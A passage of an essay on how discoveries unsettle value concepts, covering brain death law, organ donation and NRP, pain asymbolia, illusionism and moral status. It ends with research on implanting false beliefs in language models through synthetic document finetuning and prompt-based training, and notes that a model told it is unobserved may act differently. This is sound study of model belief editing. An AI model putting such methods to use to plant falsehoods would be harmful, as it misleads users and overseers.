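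Mechanical ventilators broke this connection. They push air into the lungs of a patient whose brain no longer makes her breathe, and her heart keeps beating because it has its own pacemaker. Hospitals now had patients who were warm and had a pulse but would never wake up or breathe unaided again. "Dead" had applied to people whose heartbeat, breathing and brain had all stopped, so nobody had needed to ask which of these mattered. The old concept didn't settle whether the new patients were dead, and people had to draw a more exact boundary, as they did for "mother" after the first embryo transfers.

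A lot depended on where they drew the line between life and death, because people state important moral rules in terms of death. For example, doctors mustn't kill their patients, and under the *dead donor rule*, surgeons may take vital organs only from people who have already died.

### From the Harvard committee to a model law

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. The signs were a flat electroencephalogram (a recording that shows no electrical activity in the brain), no breathing without a ventilator, and no reflexes from the brainstem, which controls breathing (Clinton 2025, *Defining Death Anew*).

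The committee's main reasons were practical. Comatose patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and American doctors had no accepted way of taking a living patient off a ventilator. Courts began to recognise a family's right to refuse such treatment only in 1976. If the patient counted as dead, doctors could turn off the ventilator, and surgeons could remove her organs while her heart still supplied them with blood. Beecher thought that the criteria for death were a technical matter, and that "only a very bold man" would try to define death itself.

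The first American court case began the same year. Surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he reached the hospital. His family hadn't consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was dead once his brain had stopped working.

The neurologist James Bernat and his colleagues Charles Culver and Bernard Gert supplied a philosophical rationale in 1981. It went roughly as follows.

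1. An organism is alive only while its parts function together as a whole.
2. The brain integrates the parts, by controlling breathing, temperature, fluids and so on.
3. So when the whole brain has permanently stopped working, the organism is dead, even if machines keep some of its parts going.

On their view, a brain-dead patient is "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems", a phrase quoted in *How many ways can you die?*. If they are right, people had always meant the end of the organism by "death", and neurologists discovered what that end consists of, as physicists did with heat.

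The philosopher Robert Veatch held that consciousness is essential to human beings, so a patient who has permanently lost it is dead even if she breathes on her own. Richard Roelofs replied that a frog without its higher brain is plainly alive, and saw no reason to treat humans differently. Elizabeth Linehan also objected to Veatch, arguing that it is worse to treat a living human as a corpse than to treat a corpse as a living human. Paul Byrne, a doctor who rejected brain death, argued that loss of function could never prove permanent loss unless the brain was physically destroyed.

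The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the US states, settled on a compromise in 1980. Under its Uniform Determination of Death Act, a person is dead once either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. A presidential commission backed the Act but avoided taking a philosophical side, since that might have lost the Act support. Bernat, Culver and Gert wanted the law to define all death as brain death and to treat a stopped heart only as evidence of it. They complained that the Act listed two standards without explaining how they were related. By Clinton's count, 37 states have adopted the Act, and the others use similar standards.

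### Bodies that stayed integrated

The rationale depended on a factual claim, that a body can't function as a whole without its brain. The neurologist Alan Shewmon had once defended brain death himself, but in 1998 he published evidence against this claim. According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, he found patients whose bodies had survived a diagnosis of brain death for these periods:

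| Survival after diagnosis | Patients |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 161 |
| 2 weeks | 67 |
| 4 weeks | 32 |
| 2 months | 15 |
| More than 6 months | 7 |

*Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* gives slightly different figures for the same study: 175 patients survived at least a week, and four of them survived more than a year. In the longest known case, meningitis destroyed a boy's brain when he was four. He lived mostly at home, with a ventilator and a feeding tube, until his heart stopped when he was 24. The autopsy found no identifiable brain tissue.

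Such bodies keep their temperature and chemistry stable, get rid of waste, heal wounds and fight infections. Some have sustained pregnancies. *Healthy Baby Delivery After 100 Days of Somatic Support* describes a 26-year-old woman whose brain died in the eighteenth week of pregnancy. Doctors delivered her healthy child 100 days later.

These cases are unusual. *Taking the pulse of brain death* (2024), a meta-analysis of 1,610 patients, found that their bodies survived eight days on average, and that younger patients lasted longer. In a Taiwanese study that *Somatic survival and organ donation among brain-dead patients* cites, the hearts of 97% of the 73 patients stopped within a week despite continued treatment. But even rare cases count against the rationale, because if the brain is what makes a body an organism, no body should go on healing and growing for twenty years without a working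 one.

A ventilator moves air but doesn't heal wounds or clear bacteria from the blood, which counts against the claim that the ventilator and the nurses did the integrating. How much integration an organism needs is a harder question. One of Shewmon's tests sets a low standard, counting a body as an organism if it has at least one property that belongs to the whole and arises from its parts acting on each other. *How many ways can you die?* argues that biologists have several concepts of an organism, and so several concepts of its death.

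### Three responses

In 2008 the US President's Council on Bioethics accepted that the body can stay integrated without the brain, but most of its members kept the brain criterion for death and gave a new reason for it. They argued that an organism stays alive through its own interactions with its surroundings. It must be open to the world, act to get what it needs, and have an inner drive to do so. They took consciousness and the effort to breathe as signs of this activity, and concluded that a patient who has permanently lost both is dead, even if a ventilator still moves her chest.

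This has the advantage of counting a conscious patient who can't breathe as alive. But one can ask why the effort to breathe should count when the work of fighting an infection doesn't. The Council also gave up the integration theory but kept the conclusion it had supported. That may be reasonable, since people can be surer that a patient is dead than of any theory of why. But it suggests that the integration theory was not what had convinced most supporters.

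Shewmon's evidence led other people to return to the heartbeat as the criterion for death. *The ethics of donation and transplantation* argues that if death is the loss of integration, a body that intensive care can sustain indefinitely isn't dead. Under the dead donor rule, this conclusion would end the transplant of organs from brain-dead donors whose hearts are still beating.

Robert Truog, a doctor, and Franklin Miller, a bioethicist, agreed that brain-dead patients are alive, but proposed giving up the dead donor rule instead. In their view, taking a patient's vital organs is justified if she or her family has validly consented and has already decided to stop the treatment that keeps her alive. She will die either way, and dying in the operating theatre can't harm her. Truog and Miller thought the rule's purpose was to protect patients from harm and from being used without consent. Someone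 who thinks doctors must never kill, whatever the patient wants, will find this account inadequate.

According to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, some legal scholars would keep both the criterion and the rule but openly call brain death a legal fiction, a clear line that the law treats as death for convenience.

### The same patient in different places

Doctors in Britain and the United States know the same facts about the brain, but the British medical profession defines death as the permanent loss of both consciousness and the ability to breathe, and holds that the death of the brainstem is enough for this. British courts have accepted that view without a statute. The difference seldom matters in practice, because doctors in both countries test for coma, brainstem reflexes and breathing. But a haemorrhage can destroy a patient's brainstem and leave some activity higher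 in her brain. British doctors would consider her dead even though she would still be alive under the wording of the American Act.

*An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that in New Jersey, someone with a religious objection to brain death can require doctors to wait until the heart stops before declaring death. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead, and her family moved her to New Jersey. Her body lived until June 2018. *Lessons from the Case of Jahi McMath* reports Shewmon's view that by then she was minimally conscious. If he was right, her loss of brain function hadn't been permanent, and the case calls into question her diagnosis rather than the definition of death. *Taking the pulse of brain death* found no patient who had recovered after surviving brain death for a week or more.

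Japan's 1997 transplant law went further by counting a brain-dead patient as dead only if she had agreed in writing to donate organs and to accept a diagnosis of brain death, and her family didn't object. Of two patients in the same condition, one could therefore be legally dead and the other alive because only one had signed a form. Since 2010, families have been able to consent for a relative who left no refusal.

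The argument from these differences is that informed legislators would have agreed if the facts determined what death is. It is a fairly good argument, but a law is weak evidence of what the legislators who passed it believe about death. New Jersey's legislators may have thought brain-dead patients were dead but wanted to respect their neighbours' religion. Many Japanese people distrusted transplant surgeons after a 1968 heart transplant because they suspected that the donor had been alive. American states adopted the Act largely because they wanted a uniform law.

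The US has not agreed on a new legal definition of death. The Hastings Center notes that about half of patients diagnosed as brain-dead still have a working hypothalamus, which helps control how concentrated their urine is. These patients therefore haven't lost "all functions of the entire brain", the wording used in the Uniform Determination of Death Act. A 2023 draft revision of the Act would have required only permanent coma, no spontaneous breathing and no brainstem reflexes, which is close to the British standard. The National Catholic Bioethics Center and the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (2023) objected that this replaced whole-brain death with partial brain death.

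NYU Langone describes a survey of 41 organisations, 34 of which wanted the Act revised. Medical groups wanted the law to match their tests, while patient advocacy groups wanted it to require a family's consent before doctors removed a ventilator. The commission paused its work in September 2023, and Clinton still described the pause as indefinite in December 2025. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the revision, write in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that the search for a widely acceptable definition needs more time. By their figures, doctors use brain criteria for fewer than one in 200 American deaths, so most people can live under the Act without noticing the problem.

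### Restarting the blood but not the brain

The current American dispute is about *normothermic regional perfusion* (NRP), a way of keeping a donor's organs in good condition. A family decides to stop treating a patient who has no hope of a meaningful recovery. Her heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes to be sure it won't restart by itself, and they declare her dead. Surgeons then block the arteries to her head and pump warm, oxygenated blood through the rest of her body, which may make her heart beat again.

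In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that these donors are no longer dead. Doctors declared them dead because their circulation had stopped, and then restored it. The American College of Physicians raised a similar objection in 2021, and Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) reports that the group described the procedure as inducing brain death after the heart has stopped. According to Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method*, the heart surgeon Nader Moazami and his colleagues answer that NRP respects both the dead donor rule and the legal definition of death.

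For people who think all death is brain death, the pump doesn't affect whether the donor is dead as long as no blood reaches the brain. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries, most of them with long experience of organ donation. At least three quarters agreed that death should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function, and that NRP is acceptable if surgeons keep blood from the brain. They also wanted to keep the dead donor rule even for patients who would like surgeons to start earlier. But they reached no consensus on which definition the world should adopt.

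In their usage, a function is permanently absent if it won't return by itself and nobody will restore it. After five minutes without circulation, the first condition seems to be met, since the longest recorded delay before a heart restarted by itself is 4 minutes and 20 seconds. The second condition depends on what the doctors intend to do, so whether the patient is dead at that moment also depends partly on their intentions. If they changed their minds and tried to resuscitate her, they might succeed.

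Part of the dispute is factual. In November 2025 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, confirmed reports of blood returning to donors' brains during NRP. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) calls such events extremely rare and names failed clamps and unnoticed blood vessels as possible causes. On 6 November 2026 OPTN's board approved the first national policy on NRP, which takes effect on 6 December. It requires surgeons to cut the arteries above the clamps as well, so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away. Critics told NPR that most surgeons already did this. The transplant surgeon Claire Morgan, who first reported such cases to the government, doubts that the policy protects donors much more than before.

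Measurements of blood flow can show whether the new precautions work. Both sides care about the result, and OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* reports broad agreement that surgeons must stop if a donor shows signs of life. The measurements can't resolve Smith's (2026) objection, in *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death*, that the procedure is wrong however well surgeons perform it.

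### Which definitions the facts excluded

The evidence ruled out the old assumption that heartbeat, breathing and brain function end together. It also ruled out the claim that a body can't function as a whole without its brain, which was the original rationale for brain death. Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) shows that a heart that has been still for five minutes can often beat again, so "irreversible" can't mean that nobody could restart the circulation. The standard tests for brain death don't establish that every brain function is lost, because many patients declared dead by them still have a working hypothalamus.

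At least four definitions remain, and they give different verdicts on three kinds of patient:

| Death is the permanent end of | Whole brain destroyed, on a ventilator | Brainstem destroyed, some activity above it | Unconscious for good, breathing unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circulation | alive | alive | alive |
| All brain functions | dead | alive | alive |
| Brainstem functions | dead | dead | alive |
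| Consciousness | dead | dead, if she can't be conscious | dead |

Informed people still defend each of these definitions. Perhaps before ventilators people had no view, even an unspoken one, about which function mattered. Or perhaps they had always cared about different things from one another, and the old concept of death hid this because everything they cared about ended at once. These explanations differ in how people would have answered if someone had described a brain-dead patient to them in 1930.

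Veatch and Roelofs probably did differ all along. People disagreed about what a person is long before intensive care existed. Someone who thinks a human being is essentially a conscious mind has a reason to call the permanently unconscious dead, while someone who thinks a human being is an animal, like a frog, has a reason not to.

Hidden differences explain other cases less well. Orthodox rabbis share a body of law but disagree about whether brain death is death, as *The Halakhic Heartbeat at the Edge of Life* describes. In the Talmud's discussion of a man buried under a collapsed building, rescuers check whether he is breathing. The text doesn't settle whether the end of breathing is death itself or only a sign that the heart has stopped, a question its writers had no reason to ask. The question seems to have been open for a believer who takes her view of death from these texts.

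The Harvard committee's reasons fit neither explanation especially well. Its members wanted to spare families, free hospital beds and make transplants possible, and these aims favoured a brain criterion regardless of what people had thought death was. So when a society's old value doesn't settle which successor concept it adopts, other values can. Individuals are left in different positions. A woman who has always thought of her husband as a conscious mind may be able to learn from his doctors whether he has died. If she has never had a view about what his death would consist in, she can understand every test result and still not know whether he is dead.

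## Pain, welfare and doubts about consciousness

Pain looks like a safer basis for a value than death or personal identity, because a patient can know that she is in pain without test results and doesn't seem to need a theory to know that it is bad. Hedonists base all of ethics on pain and pleasure. But neurologists have described patients who seem to have some parts of pain without others, and some philosophers deny that anyone's pain has the felt quality that seems to make it bad.

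### Pain without painfulness

In 1928, Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described patients who smiled or laughed when someone hurt them. One said "that hurts" and stretched their hand further towards the examiner. This rare condition, *pain asymbolia*, usually follows damage to a part of the brain called the insula.

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) describes a 1988 study by Berthier and colleagues of six patients with pain asymbolia. The patients tolerated pinpricks, pinching and heavy pressure without complaint. Three of them also took a test with electric current, which they first called painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five other people. But the range between the level they called painful and the level they couldn't tolerate was over 600% greater than for the other five.

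The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that asymbolic patients feel pain that doesn't hurt. He also discussed a man with the opposite problem, whom Aydede describes in a review of Grahek's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*. The man had damage in brain areas that process bodily sensations. When researchers heated his left hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder, and he wanted to avoid it. But he rejected every description they suggested, including "hot", "burning" and "slight pain".

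If Grahek is right, people have used "pain" for two things that almost always occur together, a sensation and its unpleasantness. Suppose a nurse has a rule against causing pain and has to inject both kinds of patient. She should worry about the asymbolic patient if her rule is about the sensation, and about the other man if it is about the unpleasantness. She can't learn which from brain scans, but she can probably find out by asking herself why she has the rule. Most people want to spare others pain because it hurts, so most would choose the unpleasantness. She would still have to guard the asymbolic patient against injury, since pain no longer makes him protect himself.

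A person may be able to find pain unpleasant without minding it. According to Grahek, people who have had a prefrontal lobotomy still find their pain unpleasant and complain bitterly when someone draws their attention to it, but otherwise they don't worry about it. The nurse may never have asked herself whether she objects to the unpleasant feeling itself or to a person's minding it.

Griffith and Kind doubt that asymbolic patients feel pain at all. Two patients in a 1948 report repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. One of Schilder and Stengel's patients said it hurt but didn't know what "it" was and suggested it might be her heart. Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or using language. Griffith and Kind add that if pain essentially consists of a sensation and its unpleasantness, the sensation alone can't be pain.

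Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that pain may have typical features without having essential ones. Humans typically have kidneys, but a person on dialysis who has none is still human. They also point out that some asymbolic patients had no language problems, and that pain without distress is more common than asymbolia. Patients on morphine, for instance, often report that for a while the pain is still there but no longer bothers them.

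Klein instead argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that asymbolic patients have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. Their pain might then be like anyone else's, but they relate to it differently. This difference matters more to the nurse than whether to call their experience pain. If Klein is right, ordinary pain is bad for people partly because they care about their bodies, and the nurse's rule may not have been about the feeling alone.

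### A word for many mechanisms

Corns (2017), in *Why pain is not a natural kind*, argues that "pain" is not useful for scientific generalisations. Aspirin relieves many headaches because it acts on inflammation, but it doesn't relieve others that feel much the same because other mechanisms mainly cause them. According to Corns, every pain results from several mechanisms, including genetic, cognitive and memory mechanisms, which combine differently each time. Scientists would therefore predict and explain more by studying these mechanisms than by studying pain.

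Corns thinks a doctor should take a report of pain seriously and look for the cause, as a parent does when a child reports an "owie". She doesn't conclude that pains are unreal. Gligorov objects in *Eliminativism Redux* (2025) that scientists and patients use the same word, so a good reason for scientists to drop "pain" would be a good reason for everyone to drop it. She would rather keep the word in both science and everyday speech, since neuroscience already shapes what people ordinarily mean by it.

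This dispute matters little to someone who values relief from pain. A woman with a headache wants it to stop, whichever mechanisms produce it. If she learns that headaches have many causes, that correction may change which drug she takes, but it gives her no reason to value something other than relief.

### The claim that felt quality is an illusion

Philosophers call an experience *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to have it, such as the way a toothache feels or coffee smells. *Sentience* is the capacity for such experiences or, in a narrower sense, for pleasant and unpleasant ones. Many people think sentience determines which beings matter morally. For example, they care about conscious pain during surgery, but hardly at all about any pain-related brain activity that remains in an anaesthetised patient.

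*Illusionism* is the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist but only seems to. Keith Frankish, its best-known current defender, says in a passage quoted in *Are Feels Real?* that people certainly see, hear and feel pain, and that illusionists deny only a theory of what these experiences are. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism* (2025), a summary that Frankish checked, his view is that the brain represents its states as having private, irreducible qualities that nothing actually has. Similarly, a drawing can show a staircase that climbs forever, although nobody could build one.

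Materialism, the view that minds consist entirely of physical processes, has been very successful, but there are strong arguments that no physical process could amount to the felt quality of pain. Illusionism is attractive mainly because it removes this conflict. If nothing has that quality, materialists don't have to explain it. In *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to his critics, Frankish notes that similar ideas appear in ancient Buddhist philosophy, so they don't come only from excessive respect for science.

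Other materialists say that phenomenal consciousness exists but isn't quite what it seems. If being irreducible is part of what people mean by "felt quality", materialism eliminates it, as physics eliminated caloric. If they mean whatever goes on in them when they seem to notice such a quality, materialism can reduce it to something in the brain, as physics reduced heat to the motion of molecules.

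### The normative challenge

Galen Strawson wrote that if an illusionist such as Daniel Dennett is right, "no one has ever really suffered". In *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* (2019), François Kammerer, who is an illusionist himself, asks whether illusionists can avoid conclusions of this kind. One can state the problem as an argument:

1. Suffering is bad because of its phenomenal quality, the way it feels.
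2. Nothing without phenomenal quality is good or bad in itself.
3. Nothing has phenomenal quality.
4. So nothing is good or bad in itself, including what people call suffering.

An illusionist accepts step 3. If she also accepts steps 1 and 2, she becomes a nihilist. Kammerer's *moderate* option is to reject step 2 but keep step 1, at least as a claim about how bad phenomenal suffering would be if it existed. The *conservative* option is to reject step 1 as well.

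Kammerer tests step 1 by imagining a man called Piotr, who wakes every night to an hour of the worst pain imaginable. He can't move or speak, and by morning he has forgotten it completely. The hour seems terrible because of how it feels, even though it has no effect on the rest of Piotr's life. Kammerer then imagines a *zombie* Piotr, a physical duplicate whose states have no phenomenal quality. Every night this duplicate judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop. Kammerer finds the duplicate's hour bad too, but less bad than Piotr's.

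According to illusionism, everyone is in the duplicate's position. An illusionist who shares Kammerer's reaction should therefore conclude that actual pain is less bad than people think, unless something else about it happens to make it exactly as bad. The same could be true of torture and factory farming. Kammerer still prefers the moderate option, because he thinks it would be strange if such a large change in people's view of the mind left their values unchanged.

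A conservative could say that pain is bad because people dislike it and want it to stop, which requires no phenomenal quality. On this view, phenomenal quality was only a theory about why pain is bad, and people can drop that theory and still object to pain. Johnston similarly argued that people's concern for themselves never depended on believing in souls.

Kammerer replies with a third man, Andrei, whose brain and behaviour are exactly like Piotr's but who, by stipulation, feels bliss. If dislike in this purely functional sense were what made Piotr's hour bad, Andrei's would be equally bad, which Kammerer finds unacceptable. The conservative's best answer is probably that nobody can judge these cases fairly, because the illusion of phenomenal quality is so strong that people imagine the zombie as lacking something they themselves have. If they could fully believe illusionism, they would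 see that the zombie's pain is just pain. This answer is consistent but hard to test, because even convinced illusionists seem unable to shake off the illusion.

### Using a value as evidence

Someone who finds all these options unacceptable can reject illusionism instead. She is more certain that suffering is bad than she is of any theory of consciousness, so if illusionism implies that suffering isn't bad, she concludes that illusionism is false. The philosopher Brian Cutter made a similar argument against materialism more generally in 2017. In such arguments, a value is the reason for correcting a belief about what exists, which is the reverse of the cases in which a discovery unsettles a value.

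This inference can be legitimate, but only if it starts from a judgement that could be true or false, rather than from a preference. Tegmark's AI, which wanted souls to go to heaven, couldn't conclude from that goal that souls existed. Similarly, illusionism would be depressing to believe, which gives people a motive to reject it but no evidence against it.

Suppose, then, that people know that suffering is bad. To get from there to the falsehood of illusionism they also need a link, the claim that suffering could be bad only because of its phenomenal quality. Let *B* be the claim that some actual suffering is bad, *L* the link and *I* illusionism. The three can't all be true, so

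$$P(I) \le 1 - P(B \text{ and } L)$$

Someone who is 99% sure of *B* and 95% sure of *L* must be at least 94% sure of both, so she can give illusionism a probability of at most 6%. If she is only 60% sure of *L*, that limit rises to 41%. Even if she were certain that suffering is bad, her doubt about the link would still allow illusionism a probability of up to 40%.

The woman who was honest because her ancestors required it could have argued in the same way, saying that honesty matters, that it could matter only if the ancestors require it, and that the ancestors therefore exist. Most people would tell her instead to doubt that honesty depends on the ancestors. The link between suffering and felt quality is more plausible than hers, as Piotr's case illustrates, but it is still a philosophical theory about what makes pain bad, and someone can be sure that a toothache is bad while being much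 less sure of the theory.

*Suffering is bad* defends *B* by arguing that a person can be indifferent to someone's suffering only if she doesn't fully understand that he is suffering. One might object that a sadist could fully understand the suffering and enjoy it more because of it. Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish *L*, because an illusionist can say that understanding a man's suffering means understanding how badly he wants it to stop.

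Illusionists can also question how people know *B*. If people know it by introspection, illusionism gives them a reason to distrust that knowledge. Kammerer thinks they know it instead by grasping the concept of phenomenal pain, much as someone can know that dragons would be frightening even though there are none. But this shows only that phenomenal pain would be bad if it existed, while the argument against illusionism requires that actual suffering be bad because of its phenomenal quality.

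Using values as evidence about consciousness also carries a practical danger. Critics of consciousness science warned in 2026 that its theories are often untestable and that people attach great moral importance to them, so researchers may end up producing theories that justify what society already does. For example, a person who eats crabs has a reason to favor a theory on which crabs feel nothing. To use values as evidence, people need some way to tell moral insights from convenient beliefs. The argument from suffering is therefore some evidence against illusionism, but probably not enough to outweigh a good case for it.

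### What could replace sentience

A materialist who isn't persuaded by that argument needs something else to care about, and the obvious candidate is whatever state people have been mistaking for phenomenal pain. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a report on moral status for Open Philanthropy, describes spraining his ankle, noticing nothing for a few seconds, and then feeling a rush of pain. He hoped that nothing like it, whatever it was, ever happened to fish. He seems to have identified the feeling by example and left it to science to discover its nature, as people did with gold.

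In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), Kammerer gives two reasons why this won't settle what matters. One is *indeterminacy*. Suppose that in humans the state turns out to be a certain way of broadcasting information throughout the brain. Other animals will have processes that partly resemble it. A broad description of what the process does may fit a fish, while a detailed description of the nerve cells involved fits only mammals. Both descriptions fit the human sample, so the sample doesn't determine whether the word applies to fish. This is the qua problem again, but here a decision about a word would determine how to treat an animal.

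A theory of consciousness could avoid this by assigning everything an exact degree of consciousness. Integrated information theory arguably does, but it also implies that some very simple physical systems are more conscious than a human. This implication makes consciousness look like a poor guide to moral status.

Kammerer's other reason concerns *justification*. People trusted sentience as a basis for ethics because pain seemed obviously bad when they attended to it. If pain isn't what it seems to be, they lose that reason, even if science identifies the underlying state exactly. He compares this to discovering that "God" refers to the whole of nature, or to aliens running the universe as a simulation. People who thought they should obey God because he was perfectly good would have no such reason to obey the aliens.

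Leonard Dung has disputed Kammerer's reasoning and defended the moral importance of sentience. Kammerer (2024) stands by his position in *Sentientism still under threat*. The argument from justification seems stronger than the one from indeterminacy, which assumes that moral status can't be indeterminate. The woman who learned embryology might reasonably come to think that it can be.

Kammerer suggests basing ethics on desires instead. An animal in pain usually wants it to stop, and researchers can study what animals want without settling what it is like to be them. Desires also vary in complexity. On some views, even a bacterium can value one state of its surroundings above another in a very basic way. A human can want a friend to flourish and want to keep wanting this. Kammerer advises against looking for a new property that sharply separates beings that matter from those that don't.

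This proposal may have the problems it is supposed to solve. If desires come in so many grades, whether a simple animal has one may be as unclear as whether it is conscious. People may also think that frustrated desires matter largely because of how frustration feels. Kammerer answers that one can define desire by what it does, and then ask what reasons remain for caring about it. But in his own example, Andrei has the same functional desires as Piotr and his hour still seems less bad, which suggests that those reasons are weaker without feeling.

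Some philosophers favour similar views without relying on illusionism. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues that theories based on phenomenal consciousness often assume what they set out to prove and can't explain why some animals seem to matter more than others. He thinks moral status may depend on what a mind can do. By contrast, *Why we should be experientialists about suffering* (2025) holds that all suffering is experienced, so a loss or a thwarted wish isn't suffering unless the person feels it. Frankish could accept this claim, since he believes in experiences. The claim counts against replacing suffering with frustrated desires of every kind, but it doesn't decide whether experiences have phenomenal quality.

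### A cook and a crab

Suppose a cook is about to drop a live crab into boiling water. Biologists have told her that the crab will struggle to get out, that crabs learn to avoid places where they have been hurt, and that their nervous systems process an injury in a way that resembles the human one in outline but not in detail. Suppose further that she knows every other physical fact about the crab. What she owes it depends on which successor she adopts:

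| What makes treatment bad for a being | The cook's question | Her answer about the crab |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal pain, if there is such a thing | Does it feel like anything to be boiled? | She may never know |
| Phenomenal pain, if there is no such thing | None | Nothing is bad for the crab, or for her guests |
| Having the illusion of phenomenal pain | Does the crab represent its own states as felt? | Almost certainly not, so boiling it isn't bad for it |
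| The state humans mistake for phenomenal pain | Is the crab's state similar enough? | She has to decide what counts as similar |
| Frustrated desire | Does the crab want to get out? | Probably, so it matters, though less than a human's desire |

The cook's uncertainty in the top row differs from her problem with similarity. If phenomenal pain is a real extra quality, the crab either has it or doesn't, and she can weight its pain by the probability that it does. If she thinks that probability is 30%, she can give the pain 30% of its full weight. But if the question is whether the crab's state is similar enough to a human's, she already knows how similar it is, so she has no unknown fact to assign a probability to.

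Levy (2020), in *It might not matter very much whether insects are conscious*, makes a similar point about insects and their relatives. The evidence that they are conscious has grown, but a sceptic can still reasonably doubt it, and Levy suggests that people make better progress by dropping the assumption that only conscious beings matter. Dropping it would help the cook, but she can't decide whether to do so by learning more about the crab. Kammerer means his proposal to cover machines as well as animals, so the same choice would arise for a machine that had something like desires.

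If stunning the crab first costs her nothing, she can do it without choosing a row, because no row gives a reason against it. The choice is harder for a fishing company deciding how much to spend to spare a million crabs. Someone who requires the illusion of pain would spend nothing for the crabs' sake, while someone who counts frustrated desires might spend a great deal.

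## What experiments on AI systems show

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on a new belief, leave another copy alone, and compare the two. They can't do this with the cook, because once she has a new belief about crabs, they can't see what she would have done without it. Experiments on language models could therefore show whether correcting a system's picture of the world changes what it chooses. So far, though, they have mostly changed models' beliefs about ordinary facts rather than the concepts in which people state their values.

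### Cakes at 450 degrees

*Synthetic document finetuning* trains a model on invented documents that all take some claim for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. Another language model used the description to write textbook passages, news articles and other documents, and then revised them. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't keep bringing up cakes.

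Philosophers dispute whether a language model can believe anything, so the researchers looked for behaviour and internal activity that resemble belief. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another test, a second model argued with it over four turns. They also trained *probes*, simple programs for estimating from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true.

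The model used most of the claims in related tasks and defended them in argument. When Slocum and colleagues only stated a claim in the prompt, the model also used it in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. Editing particular weights worked poorly throughout.

Training implanted obviously false claims less firmly. After training on the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. The probes missed every falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

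### Errors that spread instead of being caught

These results partly support the claim that beliefs are entangled. A false law of gravity, which conflicts with much of physics, was harder to implant than a false oven temperature for baking cakes. The false belief about oven temperature also affected answers to questions several steps removed from baking.

Yudkowsky's geologist used what he knew about rocks to reject a lie about a pebble, but the model here often accepted the lie and changed its estimate of the maintenance budget to fit. Slocum and colleagues gave similar training to Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. Its belief in the false claims hardly changed as it reasoned for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (word fragments).

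Connections between beliefs make an error detectable, but something still has to detect it. The training documents all agreed with one another, and the model never had to bake a cake, so it had no real-world results that could contradict what it had learned. An AI that ran a bakery would have had burnt cakes as evidence of the error.

The documents also account for some of the spread, since they described the claim's background and consequences as well as the claim itself. When the researchers trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions roughly as well but applied the claim less widely. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can implant a belief together with related beliefs, but not that a model would work out all of the related beliefs on its own.

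### False facts in the prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new round of training for each belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim stated before each document, and then tested it on claims it had never seen.

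An answer counted as showing belief only if it relied on the claim without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the proportion of such answers was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. On questions about a claim's consequences, the model often did nearly as well as one trained on that claim alone, but it gave way more easily when a user pushed back.

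Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared fairly often in the translation. They rarely appeared for the trained model, which is some evidence that it wasn't just pretending to believe the claim.

A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave a different result. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 of the claims, it acted on about 90% of them, but at most 20% of the time without citing the prompt, so it was mostly following what the prompt said. For claims about a model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether its behaviour changed and didn't claim that the model believed them. A model told that nobody is testing it may act differently because it believes this, or because it takes the statement as a hint about how to behave.

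### A target that was a real person

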